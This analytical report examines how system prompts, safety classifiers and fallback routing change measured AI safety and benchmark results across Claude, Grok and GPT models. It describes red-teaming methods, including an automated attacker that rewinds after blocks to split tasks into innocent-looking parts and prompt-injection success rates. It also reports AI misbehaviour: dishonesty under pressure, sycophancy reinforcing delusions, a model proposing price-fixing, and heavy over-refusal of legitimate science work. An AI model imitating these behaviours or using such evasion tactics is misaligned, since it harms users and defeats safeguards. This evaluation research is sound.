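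Grok 4 Fast's results show the effect of changing only the prompt. xAI puts a fixed safety prompt before every conversation, including those on the API, and adds the customer's own instructions after it. xAI's API customers therefore start with more protection than Anthropic's, but only against the problems that the fixed prompt covers. In a test of whether models lie under pressure, Grok 4 Fast's rate of dishonest answers fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without, when xAI added a short instruction to be truthful.

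The deployed Grok 4 Fast prompt had no explicit instruction against deception. xAI acknowledges this in the model card, but in an earlier passage it reports having implemented the honesty measure. Anyone who read only the earlier passage would have thought the product more honest than it was. xAI advised developers who need truthful answers to add the instruction themselves and keep reasoning turned on.

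### What outside testers can compare

Anthropic can run the same model with and without a given system prompt, but outside researchers usually cannot, because they don't control which model the app uses or what else the company has added around the model.

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a McGill University study, tested chatbots through both the API and the app, using another AI model to steer them towards harmful answers over long conversations. The attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 62% of the time through the API and 38% in the app. But the API test used GPT-5.3-chat, while the app mostly used a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, and sometimes the stronger GPT-5.5, so the researchers could not tell whether the app's extra safeguards or its different models had made it safer.

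Attacks on Google's Gemini succeeded slightly more often in the app (67%) than through the API (62%). Claude resisted nearly all attacks in both. The differences between companies were much larger than most of the differences between app and API. A prompt or filter in the app can do little for a model that already resists nearly all attacks, and Gemini's results suggest that an app does not always make up for a permissive model.

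An API version meant to represent the app can still behave differently from it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT app with two API versions that OpenAI provides for studying ChatGPT's behaviour. A simulated user brought up conspiracy theories or showed signs of mania or psychosis, and research assistants scored the replies over 20 turns. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and the reinforcement of delusions, through the API as in the app. It referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 did slightly better through the API. The study had only 14 conversations for each model in each setting, so the large GPT-4o difference is more convincing than the small GPT-5 one.

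Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that the system prompt may explain only part of the difference between app and API results. They put identical questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the app and the API. Most questions tested knowledge and reasoning, but some tested social bias or sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one sycophancy test, they checked whether a model sided with the writer of a post about a personal conflict, then checked again after reversing who was in the wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 percentage points worse on this test in the app than through the API.

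The researchers then added publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts to their API requests. This made the API's answers vary more between runs, much like the app's, but the average difference in scores fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers could not confirm that the app and the API used the same model.

This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's results. The claude.ai prompt contains instructions written to address faults the self-harm tests revealed, whereas a chat app's prompt is unlikely to include much about school mathematics. A prompt probably has its largest effect on behaviour it specifically addresses, as it did when xAI added its honesty instruction. To estimate the effect, an outside tester therefore needs to know the prompt's current wording, not just that a prompt exists.

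### Whether an API test is fair to the app

These differences matter when researchers publish alarming results about a well-known chatbot. In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published the study *The Illusion of AI Safety*. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the group sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse to each of GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that the group judged 63 of GPT-5's answers and 52 of GPT-4o's to be harmful.

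The group presented the results as a finding about ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarised them as showing that GPT-5 was more harmful "when integrated into ChatGPT". That is a stronger claim than one about GPT-5 alone, and supporting it would require sending the prompts through the app or an API version that behaves like it. Kirgis and colleagues found that even the API versions OpenAI built for this purpose did not reliably behave like the app.

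The date of the test matters too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that on 3 October, eleven days before MLex's summary, the company updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI said the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. Answers collected before the update would come from a version that the app's users no longer had. Behaviour can also change in the API. Kirgis and colleagues compared results for one GPT-5 endpoint from August and early October. In August it showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, but by October helpful behaviour was far more common. OpenAI's update may have caused this change, if it also reached the API.

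A company whose model does badly in an API test can reasonably object that its app has more protection. Fable 5's self-harm results show how large the difference can be, and GPT-4o directed people to help far more often in the app than through the API. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to Wang and colleagues, so a test that leaves out the app's safeguards may not reflect what many of them experience.

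The API result is still relevant despite this objection, because companion chatbots, tutoring tools and many other products use models through an API. Their users get instructions like those in the claude.ai prompt only if the developer writes them. Anthropic requires business customers who serve children to add safeguards, but it only encourages developers to add them to products whose users may be in distress.

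A customer can also make a model less safe, so Steel and colleagues are a little too reassuring when they describe the API's safety as the floor for all these products. The developer of a companion app might instruct the model never to break character, even when a user mentions suicide. An API test without a system prompt shows what a developer starts with, and the finished product may be safer or less safe.

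An app's extra protection also doesn't always work. In another 2025 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which Steel and colleagues cite, researchers used ChatGPT through accounts registered to fictional 13-year-olds. ChatGPT gave one of the accounts advice on self-harm within two minutes.

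## How classifiers change measured risk

A classifier can block an answer that the model would otherwise give, so switching one on or off can change a test result far more than editing a system prompt usually does. The size of the change, and occasionally its direction, depends on the task, the model and where the system sends flagged requests.

### Setting the threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI both screen traffic in two stages, which saves computation. Anthropic's probe adds little work because it reads values the model has already computed. A language model then checks the flagged conversations. This takes more computation because it has to read the conversations itself, but it can take in more of the context. OpenAI similarly uses its slower reasoning model only on conversations that a fast classifier has flagged.

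Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on harmful exchanges it had collected and altered to resemble the jailbreaks it was most concerned about, and on attacks generated by its own automated red-teamers. It weighted the data towards long agentic tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse.

Each stage needs a threshold, the level of suspicion at which it acts. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful. A quick screen that flags 99 of them, along with 5% of the harmless ones, sends about 50,000 conversations to the slower classifier. If that classifier blocks 97 of the 99 and 2% of the harmless ones it receives, the system misses three harmful conversations and blocks about 1,000 harmless ones. Both stages are fairly accurate, but they block about ten harmless conversations for every harmful one because harmful ones are so rare. Lower thresholds would catch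 some of the three missed conversations but block more harmless ones. The quick screen usually needs the lower threshold, since conversations it doesn't flag never reach the slower classifier.

A test made up only of harmful requests measures one side of this trade-off. A classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

Developers can also reduce over-refusal by changing what they want to block. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began allowing searches for flaws in source code but kept blocking searches for flaws in compiled programs, which are more typical of attackers. Anthropic also rewrote its biology rules in August but still blocked work, such as virology and toxicology, that could be used for good or harm, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

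In a sample of real traffic, Fable 5.1's new cyber classifiers blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's. They also caught essentially all of the examples in Anthropic's harmful set and resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's. Anthropic therefore seems to have reduced over-refusal considerably without losing much protection against the uses it still wants to block.

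### What happens before the flag

Fable 5's classifiers flagged nearly every attempt on ExploitBench, the Chrome test, but only after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Anthropic did not report how many of the benchmark's 16 steps the model had completed by then. The early steps include reproducing a crash, and the last is running the attacker's own code.

Some delay before a classifier flags an exploit is probably unavoidable. The start of an exploit can look like ordinary debugging, and a classifier that reacted immediately would block more honest programmers. But the user keeps whatever the model produced before the flag, and could take it to another model or ask for the rest in smaller pieces.

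With fallback on, Opus 4.8 would also take over a conversation that already contained many turns of a stronger model's work. Anthropic published no score for attempts that one model starts and the other finishes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the earlier work would help Opus 4.8. Its trouble completing exploits in the Firefox test suggests that the help might be small.

Anthropic's automated red-teamer better shows what an attacker can finish despite the classifiers. This agent, built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, tries to get a target model to complete short cyber tasks. It has up to 400 turns and can rewind the conversation after a block, which lets it break a task into innocent-looking parts. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5.

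Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so Fable 5's low figure reflects blocking rather than a lack of skill. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the classifiers' effect, because Anthropic reported no run on Mythos 5 without them. Human red-teamers, who can improvise more, also got some harmful answers past Fable 5's safeguards.

The 5% applies only to Fable 5. Someone who wanted help with one of these simple tasks could have used Opus 4.8, with which the same agent succeeded more than half the time. Fable 5's classifiers mainly protect against harm that only a stronger model makes possible, and these tasks were too easy to measure that protection.

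### Prompt injection with safeguards off and on

Safeguards against prompt injection serve a different purpose, because the user is usually honest and the danger is in what the agent reads. Anthropic uses probes that inspect the results an agent's tools return, such as a web page or a file, before the model acts on them. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by the agent. With auto mode on, an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

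In June, Anthropic published results with its safeguards off and with them on. The table below covers models with reasoning turned on. Each percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the fraction after it is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Attackers had ten attempts per scenario in the browser test and 200 in the others.

| Test and model | No safeguards | Deployed safeguards | Updated safeguards |
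|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71/129) | 6.5% (25/129) | 0% (0/129) |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81/129) | 0.5% (5/129) | 0.08% (1/129) |
| Browser, Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% (98/129) | 24.7% (60/129) | 1.16% (7/129) |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8/40) | 0.41% (11/40) | – |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23/40) | 2.09% (15/40) | – |
| Computer use, Mythos 5 | 0.82% (4/14) | 0.46% (3/14) | – |
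| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7/14) | 5.11% (8/14) | – |

In the browser test, Mythos 5 was slightly harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 without safeguards. With the deployed safeguards, attacks on it succeeded 13 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8. The bare-model scores would have misled anyone choosing between the two for a browser agent. The reversal depends on the reasoning setting. With reasoning off, Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 17.8% without safeguards and 0% with them, so it was harder to hijack than Mythos 5 in both cases.

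The safeguards stopped about half of the attacks that had succeeded without them on Sonnet 4.6, and nearly all of those on Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not explain the difference, though the safeguards may have suited Opus 4.8 better. Because the effect varies between models, a reader cannot estimate a product's risk by taking the score measured without safeguards and lowering it by a standard percentage.

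When Anthropic published the 0% figure, it was still planning to deploy the updated safeguards, so the 6.5% figure better described its products in early June. The 0% may also slightly understate the risk, because Anthropic built the safeguards in response to Mythos 5's result on this test. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what agents will meet, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% of scenarios.

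By September there was better evidence for an attack success rate close to zero. Anthropic ran a revised browser test of 110 scenarios in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or the smaller Sonnet 5, and one succeeded against Fable 5. Auto mode was by then available in every product that used Anthropic's Chrome connectors. However, Anthropic had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, so they were not tailored to the newer models.

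The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in July that every browser attack on Opus 5 failed across 129 scenarios, and described the model as nearly immune "in its own software". That qualification matters to anyone building a browser agent on the API, because attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded 2.09% of the time in the September test.

The safeguards made much less difference to Mythos 5 in the coding test, where few attacks had succeeded without them. The share of successful attempts fell slightly, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from eight to 11. This increase does not show that the safeguards helped the attacker, because in the newly broken scenarios the attacker had gone from no successes in 200 attempts to one. Anthropic calculated that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 45% of the time.

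The number of broken scenarios rose in computer use too, from seven to eight for Opus 4.8, although fewer attempts succeeded. A scenario counts as broken if even one of 200 attempts succeeds, so this number can rise by chance even when the safeguards are working.

The success rate over repeated attempts is worth reporting because some attackers can try many times. VentureBeat gave figures from February for attacks on Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those safeguards would have slowed a persistent attacker but not reliably stopped one.

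### When a cyber classifier makes hijacking easier

Anthropic ran its June prompt injection tests only on Mythos 5. It expected Fable 5 to inherit Mythos 5's resistance, and the classifiers and fallback to add further protection. In September, Anthropic tested the Fable models with fallback on and found that this extra layer made them less resistant in coding.

Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 9.70% of the time, compared with 0.45% for Mythos 5 in June. The two models have the same weights, and both tests used 40 scenarios and apparently the same attacker, an automated tool made by the security company Gray Swan. But in the Fable 5 test, the cyber classifier sent 99% of the answered requests to Opus 4.8, which is much easier to hijack. In the Fable 5.1 test, it sent 95%. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled in that test, and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered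 itself.

Those 369 requests are a biased sample because they include only requests the classifier did not flag. But the low success rate against Mythos 5 in June also suggests that the fallback model was responsible. The classifier was meant to keep a powerful model from helping attackers with cyber work. In these scenarios the user was not the attacker, and the classifier replaced a model that resisted hijacking with one that was often hijacked.

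Gray Swan also trained a stronger attacker, and Anthropic reported results for both attackers. In the table below, cyber and biology fallback is always on, and only the prompt injection probes change. All four models had reasoning enabled.

| Model | Original attacker, probes off | Original attacker, probes on | Stronger attacker, probes off | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
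| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The probes helped a great deal, but Fable 5 with probes still did worse against the original attacker than Mythos 5 did without safeguards. Against the stronger attacker, Sonnet 5 was the safest model with the probes off, and Fable 5.1 was the safest with them on. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 again went through the fallback model. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistically well prepared because it trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. The high rates are therefore more useful for comparing configurations than for predicting real losses.

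Fallback also caused problems in the browser test. With the prompt injection safeguards off, Fable 5.1 fell back in about 16% of attempts, which accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. In another Gray Swan benchmark, which uses attacks from public competitions, fallback made almost no difference. About 0.06% of attacks succeeded when a fallback model answered in Fable 5.1's place, and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 answered. The effect therefore depends on how often an agent's ordinary work triggers the classifier and how well the fallback model resists the attack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

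The same benchmark compares Claude with other companies' models, but possibly under different safeguards. Gray Swan tested Claude without its prompt injection probes and, as far as Anthropic knows, tested the others through their public endpoints, which may include such defences. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest competitor. If Gemini did have extra defences, the gap between the underlying models would be larger than these figures suggest. The result does not rank the products as deployed, because Claude's users often have the probes that this test left out.

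Anthropic now requires outside evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on, because it has tightened security as its models have become more capable. The results are therefore closer to what users get from Fable, but outsiders have a harder time distinguishing the model's resistance from its fallback's. The rule seems to allow exceptions for partners who meet Anthropic's security conditions.

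### The alignment audit with safeguards on

Anthropic's main alignment audit in June used AI investigators to look for misbehaviour in Mythos 5 without its deployment safeguards, with about 2,900 investigations per model. Anthropic then ran a smaller version on Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 with the production misuse classifiers on. This version had about 440 investigations per model, used a single investigator limited to 50 actions, and focused on attempts to get help with misuse.

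Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than the other two models. Over half of its transcripts included a fallback to Opus, far more than in everyday use. The audit therefore describes the model's behavior under attempted misuse and is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter the fallback. It also doesn't show how much the safeguards improved the result, because Anthropic did not run the same reduced audit on Mythos 5 without them.

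Anthropic has good reasons to concentrate on the bare model. Classifiers can hide what the model would have done, and they change more often than the model does. Many kinds of misbehaviour also never trigger them. When Andon Labs, an outside tester, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending business in competition with other models, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, which it called "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" in its reasoning. No part of the test caused a fallback, so the safeguards gave no protection against this behaviour, and testing Mythos 5 would have measured the same thing.

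Mythos is not always the more conservative choice for testing, meaning the one less likely to make the product look too safe, though Anthropic treated Mythos 5 that way in some of its June tests. When Anthropic repeated the safeguards-on audit in September, with about 720 investigations per model, Fable 5.1 with fallback scored slightly worse on several measures than Mythos 5.1 without it. The fallback models had answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on forbidden cyber work, which Anthropic attributed to its lack of cyber classifiers. It still had the other misuse classifiers, so the audit did not test the model without any classifiers.

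A worse score in this audit does not necessarily mean a more dangerous product. Anthropic says that at such low levels, the misuse measures mostly reflect how willing a model is to give slight help, rather than how much harm that help could do. An older model that answers a question Mythos 5.1 would have refused scores worse, even if its answer is less useful to an attacker.

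## Capability benchmarks when requests are refused or rerouted

Classifiers also flag questions in benchmarks that have nothing to do with safety. A cautious classifier can mistake a graduate-level chemistry question or a task about a faulty server for a dangerous request. Anthropic's API refuses flagged questions by default, while its apps reroute them, so Claude Fable 5 can score differently on the same benchmark in the API and in the apps.

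A benchmark score alone does not show whether requests were refused or rerouted. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a guide to handling these cases in the institute's evaluation software, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, which makes it "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". Testers can set the software to raise an error at a refusal, or to retry the request on a fallback model and record which model answered. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code automatically switched from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026 and noted the switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer. A tester who did not search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with the other model's work.

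### Four scores from one exam

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the classifiers flag 20 of them. The main model answers 72 of the other 80 correctly. Without the classifiers, it would also have answered 16 of the 20 flagged questions correctly. The fallback model answers 10 of those 20 correctly.

| Treatment of the 20 flagged questions | Calculation | Score | Question the score answers |
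|---|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as wrong | 72/100 | 72% | How often does a customer without fallback get a correct answer? |
| Drop them | 72/80 | 90% | How accurate is the model on the questions it may answer? |
| Use the fallback model's answers | (72 + 10)/100 | 82% | How often does a customer with fallback get a correct answer? |
| Turn the classifiers off | (72 + 16)/100 | 88% | What can the model itself do? |

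In this example, dropping the flagged questions gives the highest score, above even the run without classifiers, because those questions are harder than the rest.

The choice can also change which of two models scores higher. Suppose a rival without classifiers gets 70 of the 80 unflagged questions right and 15 of the 20 flagged ones, for a total of 85%. The rival beats the first model if refusals count as wrong or if fallback answers count, but loses if the first model runs without classifiers. It also loses, with a score of 87.5%, if the tester drops the 20 flagged questions for both models. Dropping them for only one model would compare scores on different sets of questions.

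Even the score with fallback predicts a user's results only if the classifiers flag the user's work as often as they flag the benchmark. The blended score is (1 − *f*)*a* + *fb*, where *f* is the share of questions flagged, *a* is the main model's accuracy on the rest, and *b* is the fallback model's accuracy on the flagged ones. Here that is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. If the classifiers flagged only 2% of a user's work, and the work was as difficult as the benchmark, the user would get correct answers about 89% of the time.

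### How evaluators scored Fable 5

Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5 before launch with fallback on and published blended scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback, mostly on science questions, in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks. Anthropic had said that fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions. Both figures can be right, because the index probably contains more advanced science than ordinary use does.

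Fable 5 came first on the index with 64.9 points. It also came first on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, with 53%, more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8. However, Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in Fable 5's run. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on those questions as on the whole exam, it contributed about four of the 53 points. Counting refusals as wrong would then lower Fable 5's score to about 49%, which would still be the highest.

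The choice mattered much more on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Vals AI, which also runs benchmarks, met so many refusals on biology and cybersecurity that it used Opus 4.8 as a fallback, according to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026). The combination scored 93.18%. Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 55.56% on that basis and fell from second place to 94th.

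The 37.6 points lost without fallback were all correct answers from Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 was right about 93% of the time on the flagged questions, the classifiers must have flagged about 40% of the exam, and Fable 5 must have been right about 93% of the time on the rest. The 55.56% score therefore mostly measures how much of GPQA the classifiers flagged, not how well Fable 5 understands science. It is still useful to a chemist who plans to use the API without fallback, because it shows that many of their requests could be blocked.

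The 93.18% is not very informative about fallback either. Anthropic measured 94.1% for Mythos 5, which lacks the extra classifiers, and considers GPQA saturated, meaning the best models all score near the top. Replacing one strong model with another hardly changes the result on such an exam. Averaging across benchmarks can also hide the effect. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's composite score on the Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

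Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on long professional tasks. Two groups linked to the University of California, Berkeley, lead the benchmark, according to Snorkel AI, which helps fund it. The evaluators separated the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate on rerouted tasks was 17.6%.

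The drop from 22.8% to 17.6% probably came mainly from the change of model. The two groups contain different tasks, so the rerouted ones could have been harder. But GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of all tasks, almost the same as its rate on the untouched ones, so the rerouted tasks were apparently no harder for it.

The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and had a composite pass rate of 22.0%, but these two figures are inconsistent. If 35% of tasks had gone to Opus 4.8 at the reported pass rates, the composite would have been about 21%. A composite of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of tasks went to Opus 4.8. The evaluators may have counted refusals and rerouted tasks differently.

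The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations, which left the public without a score. It objected to a safeguard that doesn't block any requests, Anthropic's 30-day retention of traffic on models of this class. Retention would have left a copy of the private test questions with Anthropic. Anthropic had promised not to train new models on the data, to log all human access, and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. But a private test is useful only while developers do not have the questions, and ARC Prize was unwilling to rely on a promise. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

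The following month, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported verified results for Anthropic's next Opus model, including 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The retention rule covers only Mythos-class models, which probably explains the difference.

### When a classifier fires partway through a task

In the invented exam, each question is either flagged or not. But a classifier may stop an agent after it has done much of a task, and if a second model then finishes the task, the final result reflects the work of both.

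Anthropic tested its models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 coding tasks that an agent carries out on the command line, and ran each task five times. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a classifier fired and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. This fallback cut the lead over Opus 4.8 by about 70%, from 5.3 percentage points for Mythos 5 to 1.6 for Fable 5.

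One explanation for the difference is that the stronger model's advantage was largest on tasks that look like security work. Another is that Opus 4.8 does badly when it takes over a half-finished task. With only 445 trials, part of the difference could also be chance. Running Opus 4.8 from the start on the flagged tasks would help distinguish between the first two explanations, but Anthropic did not publish that comparison.

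Testers cannot always remove such tasks in advance, because something other than the question's wording may trigger the classifier. When LatchBio, a company that builds software for analysing biological data, tested the September version, Fable 5.1, most refusals on several of its benchmarks came after the model had begun its analysis. The median run refused at this stage had already executed four commands, and in 40% of these runs the model had opened a data file in a format common in single-cell biology. A classifier might therefore fire on one attempt at a task and not on another, depending on what the model looks at. If a tester drops the refused attempts, the score covers only those in which the model happened to take a route that did not trigger the classifier.

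LatchBio recommends turning fallback on to avoid losing the work already done, but this makes the result harder to interpret. According to UK AISI, later turns in a conversation can go straight to the fallback model even if no classifier has flagged them. The API also does not report which kind of classifier fired when a fallback model answers, so the tester may know that Opus finished the task without knowing why the task was rerouted.

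### Which score to put in the headline

When Anthropic announced Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it could choose between two sets of scores. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a review on the website FindSkill.ai, reproduced the launch announcement's table, which covered both models and starred the rows where Fable 5's safeguards take effect. The table listed 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software engineering problems. The system card lists 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80% for Fable 5, but the review and The Decoder both reported 80.3% as Fable 5's score.

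For GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, the launch table used Fable 5's score of 1932, the only one of the two scores that the system card lists. The two rows are consistent with a policy of showing the higher available score, but they are too few to establish that Anthropic followed such a policy.

There is a reasonable case for using the higher score. A difference of 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro is too small to matter to a buyer. The benchmark-tracking website LLM Stats cites Anthropic as saying that the two configurations were within one to three points of each other on most evaluations. Anthropic described their performance in sessions without fallback as effectively the same. A score measured without the extra classifiers also stays valid when the developer adjusts a filter, and anyone judging the danger of stolen weights needs it.

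Most buyers cannot get Mythos 5, and it differs most from Fable 5 in the areas where the classifiers intervene. The system card's summary gives scores for both on the same test in only four rows. For several other tests, it gives a score for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. Mythos 5 scored 66.0% on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, against 56.9% for Opus 4.8. On the harder part of BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, it scored 46.1% against Opus 4.8's 40%. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A biologist who bought access in June would probably have got results closer to Opus 4.8's. A doctor might have too, to the extent that the classifiers flagged clinical questions.

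Outside measurements can help estimate how much safeguards change a score, but only if the tests were run in similar ways. Anthropic reported 59.0% for Mythos 5 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, six points more than Artificial Analysis found for Fable 5 with fallback. Most of that gap seems to come from how each organisation ran the exam rather than from the safeguards, because Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.8 was also about four points higher than Artificial Analysis's.

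Anthropic sometimes left Fable 5 out because its score would have had little meaning. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled form, which the cyber classifiers block. A chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% fallback rate on this benchmark, so a result labelled "Fable 5" would have come almost entirely from Opus 4.8.

Fable 5's capabilities could be measured directly on the many tasks that no classifier flagged, so the same article overstates the problem when it argues that Anthropic's safety measures made direct measurement impossible. It is more convincing when it complains that a score without classifiers describes a version the public cannot use, and that a score with them can change whenever Anthropic adjusts them. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench entry deals well with both problems because it gives a score for each configuration and the share of trials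 that fell back.

### Scores that changed with the classifiers

When Fable 5 relaunched in July with a stricter cyber classifier, Anthropic announced no change to the model itself, so the relaunch was a test of how much a classifier can change a benchmark score. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares results from before and after. On APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, Fable 5 solved 54.8% of tasks on the first try after the relaunch, roughly ten percentage points fewer than in June.

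Nearly all of the loss was on tasks that involve debugging a system from its monitoring data, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On tasks that involve connecting software components, it fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. The score on Mercor's benchmark of professional-services work barely changed, with 243 of 480 tasks solved instead of 246.

Mercor remarks that the relaunched model "seems to struggle with diagnosis", but the new classifier was more likely sending debugging work to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic had warned. Although Mercor gives no count of fallbacks to confirm this, scores elsewhere held steady, so a general decline in the model is unlikely. A company that chose Fable 5 for debugging because of its June score would have got a noticeably worse product in July under the same name.

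Anthropic's August changes, by contrast, cut biology fallbacks, so the June result of 55.56% on GPQA was probably out of date within two months. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) suggests that the change lasted. In September, Vals AI rescored a set of benchmarks with fallback counted as failure, and the largest effect it reported was about 12 points, on SRE Bench. If GPQA was among them, it can't have lost more than about 12 points, compared with 37.6 in June.

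SRE Bench, named for site reliability engineering (keeping online services running), provides a real example close to the invented exam. Opus models assisted with 195 of its 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 22.90% (60 tasks solved) with their help and 10.69% (28 tasks solved) when the assisted tasks were counted as failures. Dropping the assisted tasks would have given it 41.8%, since it solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone. Two people who each quote a single score from this run could therefore differ by a factor of nearly four.

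On Terminal-Bench, fallback was rarer and the fallback models succeeded more often. They helped with 23 of 267 tasks, 16 of which were successful, so counting all 23 as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. Two legal benchmarks also lost about a point each, although few people would expect legal research to trigger a safety classifier.

Evaluators' methods changed less than the classifiers did. Vals AI again published results both ways, and Artificial Analysis again used fallback answers. Artificial Analysis now reported that fallback had produced about 4% of output tokens, whereas in June it had reported fallback on about 8% of tasks. These figures can't be compared directly, because a long coding session can use many times more tokens than a short science answer, yet each counts as one task.

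Looser safeguards make it harder to judge how much a new model has improved. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) found that Fable 5.1 solved 58 of 63 runs on web programming tasks, and remarked that it "does security work now". Vellum, which sells tools for building AI products, listed Fable 5.1's launch score on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific investigations, as 52.6%, against 24.7% for Fable 5. A gain that large probably reflects a better model, but some of it could come from fewer interruptions. Testers of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released alongside Mythos 5.2 in November, also had to choose which configuration to test.

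A benchmark may also use a different fallback model from the product. UK AISI's guide lists Opus 4.8 as the only fallback the API permits for Fable 5, but Opus 5 had become the biology fallback by August. A tester who follows the guide could therefore get weaker answers to flagged questions than Anthropic's users do.

Fallback may have affected which model ranked first. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on a later version of the Artificial Analysis index, Opus 5 scored 61 points and Fable 5 with fallback scored 60. Opus 5 has no fallback for biology or chemistry. If Opus 4.8 was still answering about 8% of Fable 5's tasks, and Fable 5 would have scored 12 or 13 points higher on those tasks by itself, the two models would have tied without fallback.

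That ranking labels Fable 5 as tested "with fallback" but gives no such label to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 59. OpenAI's classifiers block answers instead of rerouting questions, so they create no blended score. They could still lower a benchmark result if a tester scores blocked answers as zero, which treats them as the model's mistakes. UK AISI's option to raise an error when a request is refused can reveal such cases, but its option to retry on another model works only with Claude.

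## Red-teaming safeguards that differ from the ones launched

Outside evaluators can usually benchmark a model after its release, but red-teamers are most useful before release, while the developer can still fix the weaknesses they find. Every fix changes the safety configuration, so the developer often launches a configuration that no red-teamer has attacked.

Development schedules make it hard to red-team the same safeguards that launch. Developers may start testing safeguards before they have finished training the model. They also have to tune activation classifiers to each model, so the final model and its final classifiers may exist together only shortly before launch. Testing also differs from conditions after launch because developers limit who may attack an unreleased model and which tools those attackers may use.

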